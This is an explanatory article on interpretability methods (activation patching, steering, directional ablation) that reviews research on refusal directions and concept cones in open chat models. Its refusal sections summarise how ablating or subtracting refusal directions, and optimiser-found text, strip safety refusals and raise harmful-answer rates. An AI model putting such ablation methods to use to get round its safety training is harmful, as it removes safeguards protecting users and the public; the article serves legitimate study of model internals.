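# What single-direction and scalar interventions on language model activations show about sufficiency

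## How a one-direction intervention works and what it can show

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent. In one common experiment, they pick a single direction in the space of activations, change the activations along that direction only, and observe the output. If the output changes as it would for a different input, they often call the direction sufficient for the behaviour. More often, the change produces only part of the behaviour. How to interpret a partial result depends on the kind and size of the change and on the other experiments run alongside it.

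### Tokens, layers and states

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. A layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector at each position is a running sum, called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes this stream as a shared channel that every component takes its input from and adds its result to, so an early component can influence any later one directly.

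The state is the vector in the residual stream at one token position after one layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model whose states each consist of 896 numbers, as its running example. A model with 24 layers computes 240 states for a ten-token prompt. A site is the layer and position, or set of layers and positions, at which an experimenter intervenes. After the last layer, the model converts the state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next.

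A direction is a vector *d* of length 1 in the space of states. The coordinate of a state *h* along *d* is a single number, or scalar, written *d·h* and found by multiplying the matching entries of *d* and *h* and adding up the products. If a model stored how positive a film review is along one direction, a glowing review would have a high coordinate along it and a hostile review would have a low one, regardless of the rest of the state.

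### From swapped inputs to swapped states

The experiments derive from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits a treatment's effect into a part that runs through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their health, so the drug has both a direct effect and an indirect effect through the aspirin.

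Vig and colleagues treated the components of a language model as mediators, like the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", a model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%. With "man" instead of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. This shift is the total effect of the swap. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they left "nurse" in the sentence and set only that component to its value for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the component at its value for "nurse".

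*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used the same operation, called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first stores the sum of the first two at some location. The experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activations at that location with those from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis holds, the output changes from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Decoding the sum from that location with a classifier gives weaker evidence, because a network can hold information that doesn't affect its output.

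Most researchers now use the term "activation patching" for the method described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). The experimenter chooses two prompts that differ in one fact, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", runs the model on the first (the source), and saves its activations. They then run the model on the second (the base), replace chosen activations with the saved ones, and measure how much the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change.

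### Four interventions

Let *h*<sub>b</sub> and *h*<sub>s</sub> be the states of the base run and the source run at the same site, and let Δ = *h*<sub>s</sub> − *h*<sub>b</sub> be the change between them.

| Intervention | New state | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patch | *h*<sub>b</sub> + Δ, which equals *h*<sub>s</sub> | How much of the output difference between the two inputs runs through this site? |
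| One-direction patch | *h*<sub>b</sub> + (*d*·Δ)*d* | How much of it runs along *d* at this site? |
| Addition (steering) | *h* + α*d* | Can a push of size α along *d* change the output? |
| Removal (directional ablation) | *h* − (*d·h*)*d* | Does the behaviour survive without the coordinate along *d*? |

Both patches take the size of the change from a real second input. For the whole-state patch, the experimenter chooses only the site and the pair of prompts, so it is a natural baseline for other interventions at that site. The one-direction patch copies one coordinate and leaves the rest of the base state unchanged. It can be extended to replace the coordinates along *k* perpendicular directions together. The set of all combinations of *k* independent directions is a subspace of rank *k*. If the combinations may not have negative weights, the set is a cone.

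Addition needs no second input, only a strength α, which the experimenter picks. Some studies first scale the direction to length 1. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, instead multiply a raw difference between two average states by 0.7 or 1.0, so the length of the added vector varies from case to case.

Removal also has variants. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, remove the direction and then rescale the remaining vector to its original length. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning inside a model, and they consider replacing a value with an average slightly more principled than setting it to zero. The documentation of *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, warns that zeroing a component necessarily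 puts the network outside its normal range.

A short formula shows what a one-direction patch depends on. For a small change, let *w* be the vector that gives the sensitivity of the output to each entry of the state. A shift *v* of the state then moves the output by *w·v*. The patch shifts the state by (*d*·Δ)*d*, so Tanyel and Ayvaz obtain an effect of

(*w·d*)(*d*·Δ).

The first factor is the sensitivity of the output to the direction, and the second is the difference between the two inputs along that direction. If either factor is zero, the patch has no effect.

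### Choosing the direction

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference of means. The experimenter averages the states for each of two groups of prompts, say harmful and harmless requests, subtracts one average from the other and scales the result to length 1. The weights of a linear probe, a classifier that labels a state according to a weighted sum of its entries, also form a direction. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of states varies most, without using labels.

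None of these recipes runs the intervention, so they choose a direction without measuring its effect on the output. They find directions along which inputs differ, the second factor in the formula, but the output may not respond to that difference. Running the intervention tests whether it does. Distributed alignment search instead trains the direction until patches along it produce a desired output, with the different risk that such a direction can move the output further than patching the whole state does.

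### Logit difference, recovery and sufficiency

Most patching studies measure the output with a logit difference, the score for one answer token minus the score for another. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. In the nurse example, the logit difference between "he" and "she" rises from about −2.0 to about +2.6 when "man" replaces "nurse", a total effect of about 4.6.

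Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than the alternatives because it responds roughly linearly to the state. Probability does not, so a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where the probability started. The logit difference has a weakness too, since it rises when a patch merely damages the model and lowers the wrong answer's logit. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026), a study of how models follow if-then rules in a prompt, therefore counts an answer as flipped only when the two candidate answers together keep at least 30% of the probability.

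Recovery turns a raw effect into a share:

recovery = (patched output − base output) / (source output − base output).

A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it moved the output as far as the source input does. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use this fraction as their measure of sufficiency in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They compute it for sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", where the right verb changes from "is" to "are". Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) apply the same fraction to accuracy in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*. They steer a model solving problems in Thai or Korean and calculate how much of the gap to its English accuracy the steering closes.

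Part of a state is sufficient for a behaviour if changing that part alone produces the behaviour. It is partially sufficient if changing it alone produces a measurable share of the behaviour, but not all of it, and a larger share than matched controls produce. It is necessary if removing it makes the behaviour fail.

Interpretability researchers use "sufficient" in a weaker sense than logicians, for whom a sufficient condition guarantees its result whatever else is the case. Song and colleagues use "partial sufficiency" operationally, for an effect under one specified intervention, and state that it implies nothing about logical sufficiency. The claim holds for a particular site, strength and set of prompts. It also depends on what the base run already provides. For example, a patch that changes "Rome" to "Paris" has to supply only the landmark, because the Colosseum prompt already establishes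 that the text is English and that a place name should follow. The criterion for success also varies. Yao and colleagues look for the smallest group of neurons that exceeds 50% on both sufficiency and necessity, while Song and colleagues accept any improvement that matched controls do not reproduce.

A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient for it, and the reverse is also possible. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C that fires only if A and B are both active. Restoring A alone in a failing run does nothing, but disrupting A in a working run breaks the behaviour, so A is necessary but not sufficient. If C needs only one of the two, restoring A is sufficient, but disrupting it does no harm because B can still activate C. Real models have similar backups, in that some attention heads take over when an experimenter disables others. This makes the disabled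 heads look less important than they are.

Removing a direction can show that a model depends on its coordinate along that direction, but it also can't show that the model depends on the information a probe decoded from it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) demonstrates this with an example of two numbers. Suppose a state holds the same yes-or-no fact *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe uses the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one decodes the fact from the second copy without loss. If later layers use the first copy, the model's accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, accuracy survives even though the model depends on that information. Jiang found the first pattern in a small model that tracks the nesting depth of brackets. Removing one direction lowered its accuracy on the task by close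 to a third, while a refitted probe still scored 1.000.

### A worked example

In this example, a state has three entries. It changes by Δ = (2, 1, 0) between the base input and the source input, and the output depends on it with weights *w* = (1, 2, 0). Swapping the whole input moves the output by 5. We test the direction along the first axis, *d* = (1, 0, 0).

| Intervention | Change of this state | Change of the output | Share of the total effect |
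|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole input | (2, 1, 0), with changes at other sites | 5 | 100% |
| Whole-state patch | (2, 1, 0) | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 80% |
| One-direction patch | (2, 0, 0) | 1×2 = 2 | 40% |
| Addition with α = 4 | (4, 0, 0) | 1×4 = 4 | 80% |

The one-direction patch has an effect of 2 units, 3 short of the full swap's 5. The whole-state patch has an effect of 4 units, which splits this gap into two parts. The first part, 4 − 2 = 2 units, could come from other dimensions of the same state, and in this example it comes from the second coordinate. The second part, 5 − 4 = 1 unit, does not pass through this state and can come only from other sites. Intervening on a subspace, a cone or a curved path at the same site may recover the first part, but recovering the second requires intervening at additional positions or layers.

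The example also shows why a recovery figure should be reported with its denominator. The one-direction patch recovers 40% of the total effect and 50% of the whole-state patch's effect. Both figures are correct, but a study that reports only the second omits the part of the total effect that bypasses the site.

In real models, the other-site part can make up the whole effect. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of instructions that tell a model not to use a certain word, patched the state at a single position, layer by layer. In layers 0 to 17, the patch changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. At layer 27, in cases where the model had obeyed, the same kind of patch raised the probability by 0.38. No direction in the early states at that position could have looked important, whatever those states contained.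 Tanyel and Ayvaz report a milder case with two film reviews that differ in two words. Patching layer 2 at only one of those words produces roughly half the effect of patching every position in that layer. For inputs of equal length, patching every position in a layer reproduces the total effect exactly, because everything after that layer depends on the input only through those states.

The subtraction relies on the output changing linearly with the state. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, under this assumption, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. Larger changes can interact, so in practice the two parts of a gap are estimates.

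The result also depends on which direction is patched. If the direction of Δ itself, (2, 1, 0) divided by √5, replaces the first axis, the one-direction patch moves the output by the full 4. This is guaranteed, because for a single pair of inputs that direction contains the entire change by definition. The test becomes informative when the same direction is used on other pairs. For a second pair whose state changes by (1, 2, 0), the whole-state patch moves the output by 5, but patching along the old direction moves it by only 3.2. A shortfall like this appears whenever different prompts change the state in different ways.

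### The strength of an addition

In the last row of the table, adding 4 units along the first axis moves the output by 4, as much as the whole-state patch does, although the natural change along that axis is only 2. Someone who ran only the addition could easily conclude that the axis carries the site's whole effect, when the second coordinate carries half of it. With α = 5, the addition would match the full input swap, including the unit of change that never passes through the site. Removal can mislead in a similar way. If the first coordinate is 6 in the source run and 4 in the base run, removing it from the source run lowers the output by 6, three times the difference between the two inputs along that axis.

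Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the effect of steering vectors in two selected settings, changing verbs from present to past tense in a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish in a Llama model. As a reference, they replaced the final token's state at the chosen layer and every later layer with states from a run that performed the task correctly. Replacing the state at the chosen layer alone gave less than 2% of that effect. Adding a steering vector at the same layer gave 54% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the median natural change. When scaled down to natural size, they had almost no effect.

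Such an addition shows that pushing activations along the direction can produce the behaviour. It does not measure how much of the behaviour the model ordinarily produces through that direction. A patch, or an addition scaled to the natural change, is better for measuring that.

### Random directions and held-out prompts

Any large enough change to a model's internal state alters the output, so researchers repeat an intervention along random directions as a control. For a fair comparison, the random change must have the same length as the original. Without this matching, a patch along a random direction would fail simply because it barely moved the state, since in a space of 4,096 dimensions a typical random direction captures only about 1/64 of the length of any given change. Wu and colleagues tried to switch a model's choice among 15 software tools by adding steering vectors to its activations.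 These vectors succeeded on 56 to 78% of 210 tool pairs, depending on the model, while random vectors of the same length succeeded on at most three pairs. In Thavarasa and Sukumar's if-then study, a learned direction recovered 0.67 of the output difference, while a random one of equal length recovered 0.03.

Removal needs a different kind of matching, because removing a random direction usually takes almost nothing out of the state. Jiang therefore also removed random directions along which the states varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction. Li and Subramani removed whole groups of components, and measured a group's necessity by how much more accuracy the model lost than when they removed a random group of the same size and composition.

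Steering along a random direction sometimes changes a model's output too. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered stories written by the open model OLMo towards or away from a category labelled SOCIAL. Compared with no steering, a random direction lowered the rate of that category by 6.58 percentage points at a strength of 16 and by 7.81 points at 32. The chosen direction had a much larger effect. At strength 16, it put the rate 23.70 points above the random control when steering one way and 17.78 points below it when steering the other. Without the control, however, an effect of six or seven points would have been little evidence that the chosen direction mattered in this experiment. A single random direction also gives only a rough idea of what arbitrary directions do.

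Song and colleagues' results show how a control can change the conclusion. On 311 mathematics problems in Vietnamese, steering with selected features raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2-9B from 48.23% to 51.77%, closing 41% of the gap to English. Steering with an equally large random set of features raised it to 52.30%. In Korean, accuracy was 52.41% with the selected features and 46.84% with random ones. By the definition above, only the Korean result is evidence of partial sufficiency, even though the selected features closed nearly the same share of the gap in both languages.

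A random direction is also a weak control because it isn't computed from the model's own states, so it differs from the chosen direction in origin as well as content. Shih and colleagues compared their steering vectors with other structured directions of equal length. The Llama model responded selectively to the vector for its task, while the Qwen model responded to several of the alternatives.

Experimenters test a direction on held-out prompts, which they did not use to find it, to check that it works beyond the examples it came from. How much these prompts should differ from the originals is a matter of judgement. Foo and Lee hold out whole categories of harmful request, so a direction computed without any requests about drugs or fraud has to work on those topics. Thavarasa and Sukumar trained a small subspace to switch a model's answer between "dog" and "cat". It succeeded every time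 on new prompts with the same two answers, but its success rate was close to zero on a new pair of answer words. The subspace was tied to two particular words, though the first test alone would have suggested a general mechanism for selecting answers. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that every patching result applies only to the kind of prompts used in the experiment.

### First tokens and written answers

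Researchers usually measure a logit difference at one token, often the first of the reply. They like it because it takes little compute and registers changes too small to alter the output. Refusals tend to open with "I'm sorry" and compliant answers with "Sure", so the scores of a few opening words indicate whether the model is likely to refuse. But an intervention can change these scores a lot without changing which word scores highest, so a model that favoured refusal strongly enough beforehand still refuses. Foo and Lee found that interventions that moved the first-token score by similar amounts in several models had very different effects on the models' answers.

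The first token can also be right when the full answer is wrong. In the tool experiments, four of the tool names began with "get". Steering a weather request towards the tool `get_news` at the last layer could only promote the token "get", which the model was about to write anyway, and it went on to write `get_weather`. Scoring only the first token would have counted this as a success, so Wu and colleagues scored the full name in their main results. However, scoring written answers can miss smaller effects, because an answer changes only when the effect is large enough to change the choice of words. A direction that carries a third of the difference between two inputs may leave every answer unchanged but still have a clear effect on the logits.

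## Refusing written requests: one direction, then a cone of directions

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, such as those for help with fraud, and to answer the rest. Refusal has become the standard test case for one-direction interventions because it is easy to provoke and to recognise in the output. In 2024, researchers reported that a single direction controls refusal. Researchers have since found many other directions that also control it, and they disagree about what this shows about the model.

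### A single direction and two tests

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests at different layers and token positions. They then tested these candidate directions on separate prompts and picked one per model. Adding the chosen direction had to induce refusal, and removing it had to suppress refusal while leaving the output on harmless requests almost unchanged.

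This selection limits the claim. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later applied the same rule to Qwen2.5 7B, and only one combination of layer and position passed. So, at least in that model, most differences between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts are not usable refusal directions. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, meaning that each model has a working direction, however one finds it.

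Adding the chosen direction made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful ones. By the definitions above, the addition tests sufficiency and the removal tests necessity.

Arditi and colleagues added the vector at one layer but removed the direction at every layer, so the two tests show different things. All later layers can still respond to an addition at one layer, so the addition shows that a change at that layer can set off a refusal. Removal at every layer prevents the model from using the direction anywhere. If refusal then disappears, the model needed the direction somewhere, but the test does not show where. The size of the change also differs, because only the addition shifts every state by the same amount.

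Subtracting the direction at the same single layer is a closer counterpart to adding it than removing it at every layer is. Wollschläger and colleagues tested both subtraction and removal on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, using the difference of means as the direction. An automatic judge scored how often the models gave harmful answers to a standard set of harmful requests. The rate was between 0.3% and 9.1% without intervention, between 53.1% and 79.7% with removal at every layer, and between 54.9% and 74.1% with subtraction at one layer. Subtraction was weaker than removal in five of the seven models, but most of the effect does not require intervening at every layer.

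These figures are not recoveries in the sense defined earlier, because there is no whole-state patch result to divide them by. Refusal is a yes-or-no outcome, so a large enough change along the direction can flip it even if the direction carries only part of what distinguishes the two kinds of request. Foo and Lee's study of spoken requests comes closer to measuring a share because it restores one number per prompt.

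### Specific does not mean unique

Random directions do not reproduce the effect. Leung (2026), in *Does a single direction mediate refusal?*, repeated both tests on a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing the difference of means lowered refusal of held-out harmful requests, but removing a random direction of matched length did not. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies the broader behaviour of declining to answer because a question is ambiguous, beyond the model's knowledge or unsafe. Pushing along random directions with increasing strength caused no systematic change, though this control was run only once.

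Stricter controls lead to the same conclusion. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tests steering vectors computed from contrasting prompts, at 109 combinations of settings. The vectors shifted the target behaviour by an average of 0.124 on held-out prompts (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144). Three kinds of control vector had average effects near zero: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from the same prompts with the labels shuffled, and vectors chosen to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts by the same amount as the steering vector. The last control matters most because it rules out the possibility that the steering vector works merely by disrupting the model more. But as the paper notes, an effect specific to one learned direction does not show that the direction is the model's only representation of the behaviour. A few random samples from a space of thousands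 of dimensions could easily miss other directions that work.

Arditi and colleagues also leave open what the refusal direction represents. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in both their content and the reply they receive, so a difference of means could capture the harm, the decision to refuse, or some of each. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Under some manipulated prompts, a model could stop refusing while its states still represented the request as harmful.

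### Training a direction to control refusal

Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient descent to search for further directions. As in distributed alignment search, they optimized a direction for the effects of intervening with it. Adding the direction had to make refusal more likely, and increasingly so at higher strengths. Removing it had to suppress refusal of harmful requests while leaving the output on harmless requests unchanged.

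For removal, the trained directions did no better than the difference of means, and the two rates differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in each of the seven models. The trained directions did better by 4 points on average when subtracted at a single layer, and they were slightly more effective at inducing refusal in most models. Their clearest benefit was that removing them affected other behavior less. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, removing the difference of means lowered the score of Gemma 2 9B from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the trained direction lowered it to 56.7. The difference of means therefore contains some information unrelated to refusal.

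### A cone and the plane around it

The next step was to train several directions together. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for *k* perpendicular unit vectors *b*<sub>1</sub>, …, *b*<sub>k</sub> such that every direction in the set

{λ<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>k</sub>*b*<sub>k</sub>, with every λ<sub>i</sub> ≥ 0}

controls refusal (the zero vector, which has no direction, is left out). This set is a cone of dimension *k*. Because the same concept is supposed to run through all of it, they call it a concept cone.

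An example with two directions shows how a cone differs from a subspace. Let *b*<sub>1</sub> = (1, 0) and *b*<sub>2</sub> = (0, 1). The subspace they span is the whole plane, and their cone is the quarter where neither coordinate is negative. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is given by a refusal score, the sum of the two coordinates. A harmful request produces the state (3, 3), which has a refusal score of 6.

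| Direction | In the cone? | Effect of adding one unit | Score after removal from (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | yes | +1 | 3 |
| (0, 1) | yes | +1 | 3 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | yes | +1.41 | 0 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | no | 0 | 6 |
| (−1, 0) | no | −1 | 3 |

All five directions lie in the plane, but only those in the cone make refusal more likely when added. Adding (0.71, −0.71) has no effect, and adding (−1, 0) makes refusal less likely. Wollschläger and colleagues forbid negative weights because many directions in the full subspace would not make refusal more likely. The sign matters only for addition. Removing (1, 0) is the same as removing (−1, 0), since both set the same coordinate to zero.

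To test a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues drew 256 random directions from it and removed them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but cones with more dimensions worked less well because more of the sampled directions had little effect. In the Qwen2.5 family, this decline began at lower dimensions in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much worse at dimension five. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger states can contain more perpendicular directions that work. A state has 1,536 entries in the smallest Qwen model they used and 5,120 in the largest. Inducing refusal was easier than suppressing it, as nearly all the sampled directions induced refusal when added, even in cones where removing many of them failed to suppress it.

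### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

The vectors that define a cone are perpendicular, and it is tempting to conclude that each controls something separate. At the site of the intervention this is correct. If *r* and *v* are perpendicular, removing *v* from a state *x* leaves its coordinate along *r* unchanged:

*r*·(*x* − (*v·x*)*v*) = *r·x* − (*v·x*)(*r·v*) = *r·x*.

The next layer, however, computes its output from the altered state, so removing one coordinate can change another even when their axes are perpendicular. Suppose the layer adds the first coordinate to the second, turning the state (3, 1) into (3, 4). If an experimenter removes the first coordinate beforehand, the layer receives (0, 1) and leaves it unchanged, so the second coordinate ends at 1 instead of 4.

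Wollschläger and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means. They then removed each direction in turn and tracked the other through the layers on 128 harmful requests, using cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones). Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the cosine similarity between the state and the other unchanged at every layer considered. They added this requirement to the training objective and applied it to the first 90% of the layers. They found several directions that nearly met it and still suppressed refusal far better than random ones. Each additional direction had a weaker effect than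 those before it.

A trained direction might also lie in a part of the space that no real input reaches. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that lowers the states' similarity to one of the independent directions. The text they found suppressed refusal in 36% of cases, about as often as removing the direction did. Ordinary tokens can therefore move the model along this direction, although text produced by an optimiser is not typical input.

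Representational independence rules out an influence of one direction on the other, but both directions can still feed the same later computation. In the table above, the two coordinates can be fully independent, and the model still adds them into one refusal score. So Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal goes beyond what this criterion tests.

### Cones for true and false statements

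Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, applied the same method to factual truth. They gave five models simple statements about cities, chemical symbols and classes of animals, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and asked whether each was true, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as output. Adding a truth direction had to change the answer for a false statement from "No" to "Yes", removing it had to change the answer for a true statement from "Yes" to "No", and answers to unrelated instructions had to stay nearly unchanged.

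Single directions worked best 60 to 75% of the way through the network and at the last token of the prompt, so Yu and colleagues trained their cones there. They sampled 64 directions from each cone and measured the switching rate, the percentage of correct answers that became wrong after they removed a direction. The table gives the average for each cone.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
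| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

In Yu and colleagues' results, a single direction already switches 98.6 to 100% of the answers, and no larger cone does better. These figures do not support their claim that more dimensions generally improve control over the answers. The three bigger models have several directions that each work, while in the two smaller ones most additional directions weaken the effect.

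A high switching rate is also easier to reach when the model must choose between two words. If removing a direction merely stopped the model from recognising the statement, and the model then answered "No" by default, the switching rate would be 100%. Comparing cones of different sizes can't rule this out. But the result does not depend on the particular answer words. Yu and colleagues obtained similar rates with "true" and "false", and with unrestricted output the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein". In this respect the truth directions are more general than Thavarasa and Sukumar's subspace, which worked only for the two words it was trained on.

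Yu and colleagues also compared the cones with the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, the first vector of each cone had a cosine similarity of 0.12 to 0.23 with the difference of means, and all other vectors had a similarity of around 0.000000001. They take this as a sign that the difference of means captures only one facet of truth. But two unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions, the size of this model's states, typically have a similarity of about ±0.02. Values millions of times smaller suggest that the training procedure forced the other vectors to be at right angles to the difference of means, in which case the values are not evidence of how the model represents truth.

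The method did not work for every concept. Yu and colleagues failed to find a meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews. For toxic language, they could not find a single direction good enough to supply training targets, so they did not obtain a valid cone.

### Does a cone mean that one direction is too few?

Each direction in a cone works alone, so finding a cone does not show that one direction is too few. That would require evidence that the best single direction misses part of the effect and that several directions together supply the missing part. A simple calculation shows that a cone can exist even when the best single direction produces the whole effect.

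If a model computes its refusal score from one weight vector *w* of length 1, only one direction matters. Five mutually perpendicular unit vectors can all form the same angle with *w*, each with a dot product of 1/√5, or about 0.45. Adding any of the five raises the score, and so does adding any combination without negative weights. A model with a single refusal direction can therefore have a five-dimensional cone of directions that raise the score.

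This simple model also reproduces some of the observed pattern. The weakest directions in such a cone are the vectors at its edges, which have 1/√*k* of the full effect, so the worst case declines as the dimension *k* grows. Wollschläger and colleagues likewise found that their cones fail first at the edges. If harmful requests move the state along *w*, removing one edge vector has an even smaller effect, lowering the score by only 1/*k*. This would explain why inducing refusal is easier than suppressing it. But in a five-dimensional cone the reduction is only a fifth, which makes it harder to explain why removal is effective. Effective removal would require a refusal score close to the threshold, an effect that accumulates over layers, or more than one refusal direction after all.

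#### Adding different refusal directions

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 sets of requests that a model should decline or might wrongly decline. The sets include hate speech, crime, incomplete questions, tasks beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat it as a person. They computed a separate difference-of-means direction for each set. In Gemma 2 9B, directions from different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Directions computed from different samples of the same category had similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences between categories.

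Joad and colleagues then added each direction and tested the model on 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. In Gemma, all 11 directions raised the refusal rate to 92–100% on harmful prompts and 93–100% on benign ones. Most results for Llama 3 8B and an older Qwen model were similar. The main exception was the direction from incomplete questions, which raised the rates to only 65% and 70% in Llama and had almost no effect in Qwen. No direction made a model noticeably better at distinguishing harmful prompts from benign ones.

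This agreement is partly a ceiling effect, because the models refuse nearly everything at these strengths. But when Joad and colleagues varied the strength, refusals of harmful and benign prompts rose together throughout. Directions from the categories unrelated to safety needed slightly more strength to reach the same refusal rates.

A shared component would explain why such different directions act alike. If two unit directions each combine a common part with a part of their own, a cosine similarity of 0.5 means that the common part has a length of about 0.71 in each. Adding either direction then pushes the state along the common part, and a somewhat higher strength compensates for that part's shorter length. Joad and colleagues found evidence for this with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. A small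 core of features recurred across the 11 sets, while many other features were specific to one or a few sets. Steering with the ten features most associated with refusal in a set reproduced the effect, whereas steering with randomly chosen features had a much weaker and irregular effect.

The choice of direction does affect the wording of the refusal. Joad and colleagues had a language model sort the steered refusals by the reason given. In Gemma, all the refusals produced by the direction from questions that treat the model as a person cited the model's limitations (for example, "I am an AI assistant"). The direction from incomplete questions mostly produced statements that the request was unclear, and the one from crime produced appeals to safety or ethics. The pattern was less clear in the other two models, where some of these directions mostly produced safety refusals. A single direction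 may therefore account for whether a model refuses but not how it refuses, and measuring only the refusal rate would miss this limitation.

Additional directions can also fail to induce refusal. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, trained a classifier to separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations, and took the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. In Qwen3 8B, adding the main direction induced refusal. The second induced some refusals but soon made the text meaningless, and the remaining three had little or no effect. By contrast, almost all the directions sampled by Wollschläger and colleagues induced refusal. Winninger does not rule out an implementation error, but the results probably differ because Wollschläger and colleagues trained their directions to induce refusal, while Winninger's classifier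 only had to separate the two kinds of request.

#### Removing several directions together

Removal provides better evidence that a single direction falls short. In Gemma 2 2B, Wollschläger and colleagues removed growing numbers of representationally independent directions at once. Refusal fell with each further direction removed, and removing four or more suppressed it further than removing the difference of means did. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such gain. Winninger found larger gaps in Qwen3 8B, where the rate of harmful answers was 20% after removing one direction, 62% after three and 73% after five. In the 14B model, the rate was only 19% even after removing five. Removing random directions had no effect in either model, though this is a lenient control for removal, as explained earlier. Winninger also warns that the scores depend on which language model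 judges the answers. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) still describes the number of dimensions refusal requires as unclear.

Joad and colleagues also tested removing directions on a pool of requests from all categories. Removing the direction of any one category usually cancelled few refusals (0 to 14.1% in Gemma). Removing a single difference-of-means direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets cancelled 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama and 87.1% in Qwen. The low figures for single categories are hard to reconcile with the same paper's finding that removing the direction computed from general safety prompts suppresses most safety refusals. But in Gemma and Llama, the mixed direction cancelled far more refusals than the single-category directions did, and it is still only one direction. Some of the apparent need for several directions therefore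 comes from computing one direction from too narrow a set of prompts.

### How an added refusal vector acts on later layers

Whether different directions are different mechanisms depends on what later layers do with them. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) traced how later layers use these directions in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. An attention head computes weights that determine which earlier positions it attends to, and it copies information, called values, from those positions. A vector added to the residual stream can alter either the weights or the values.

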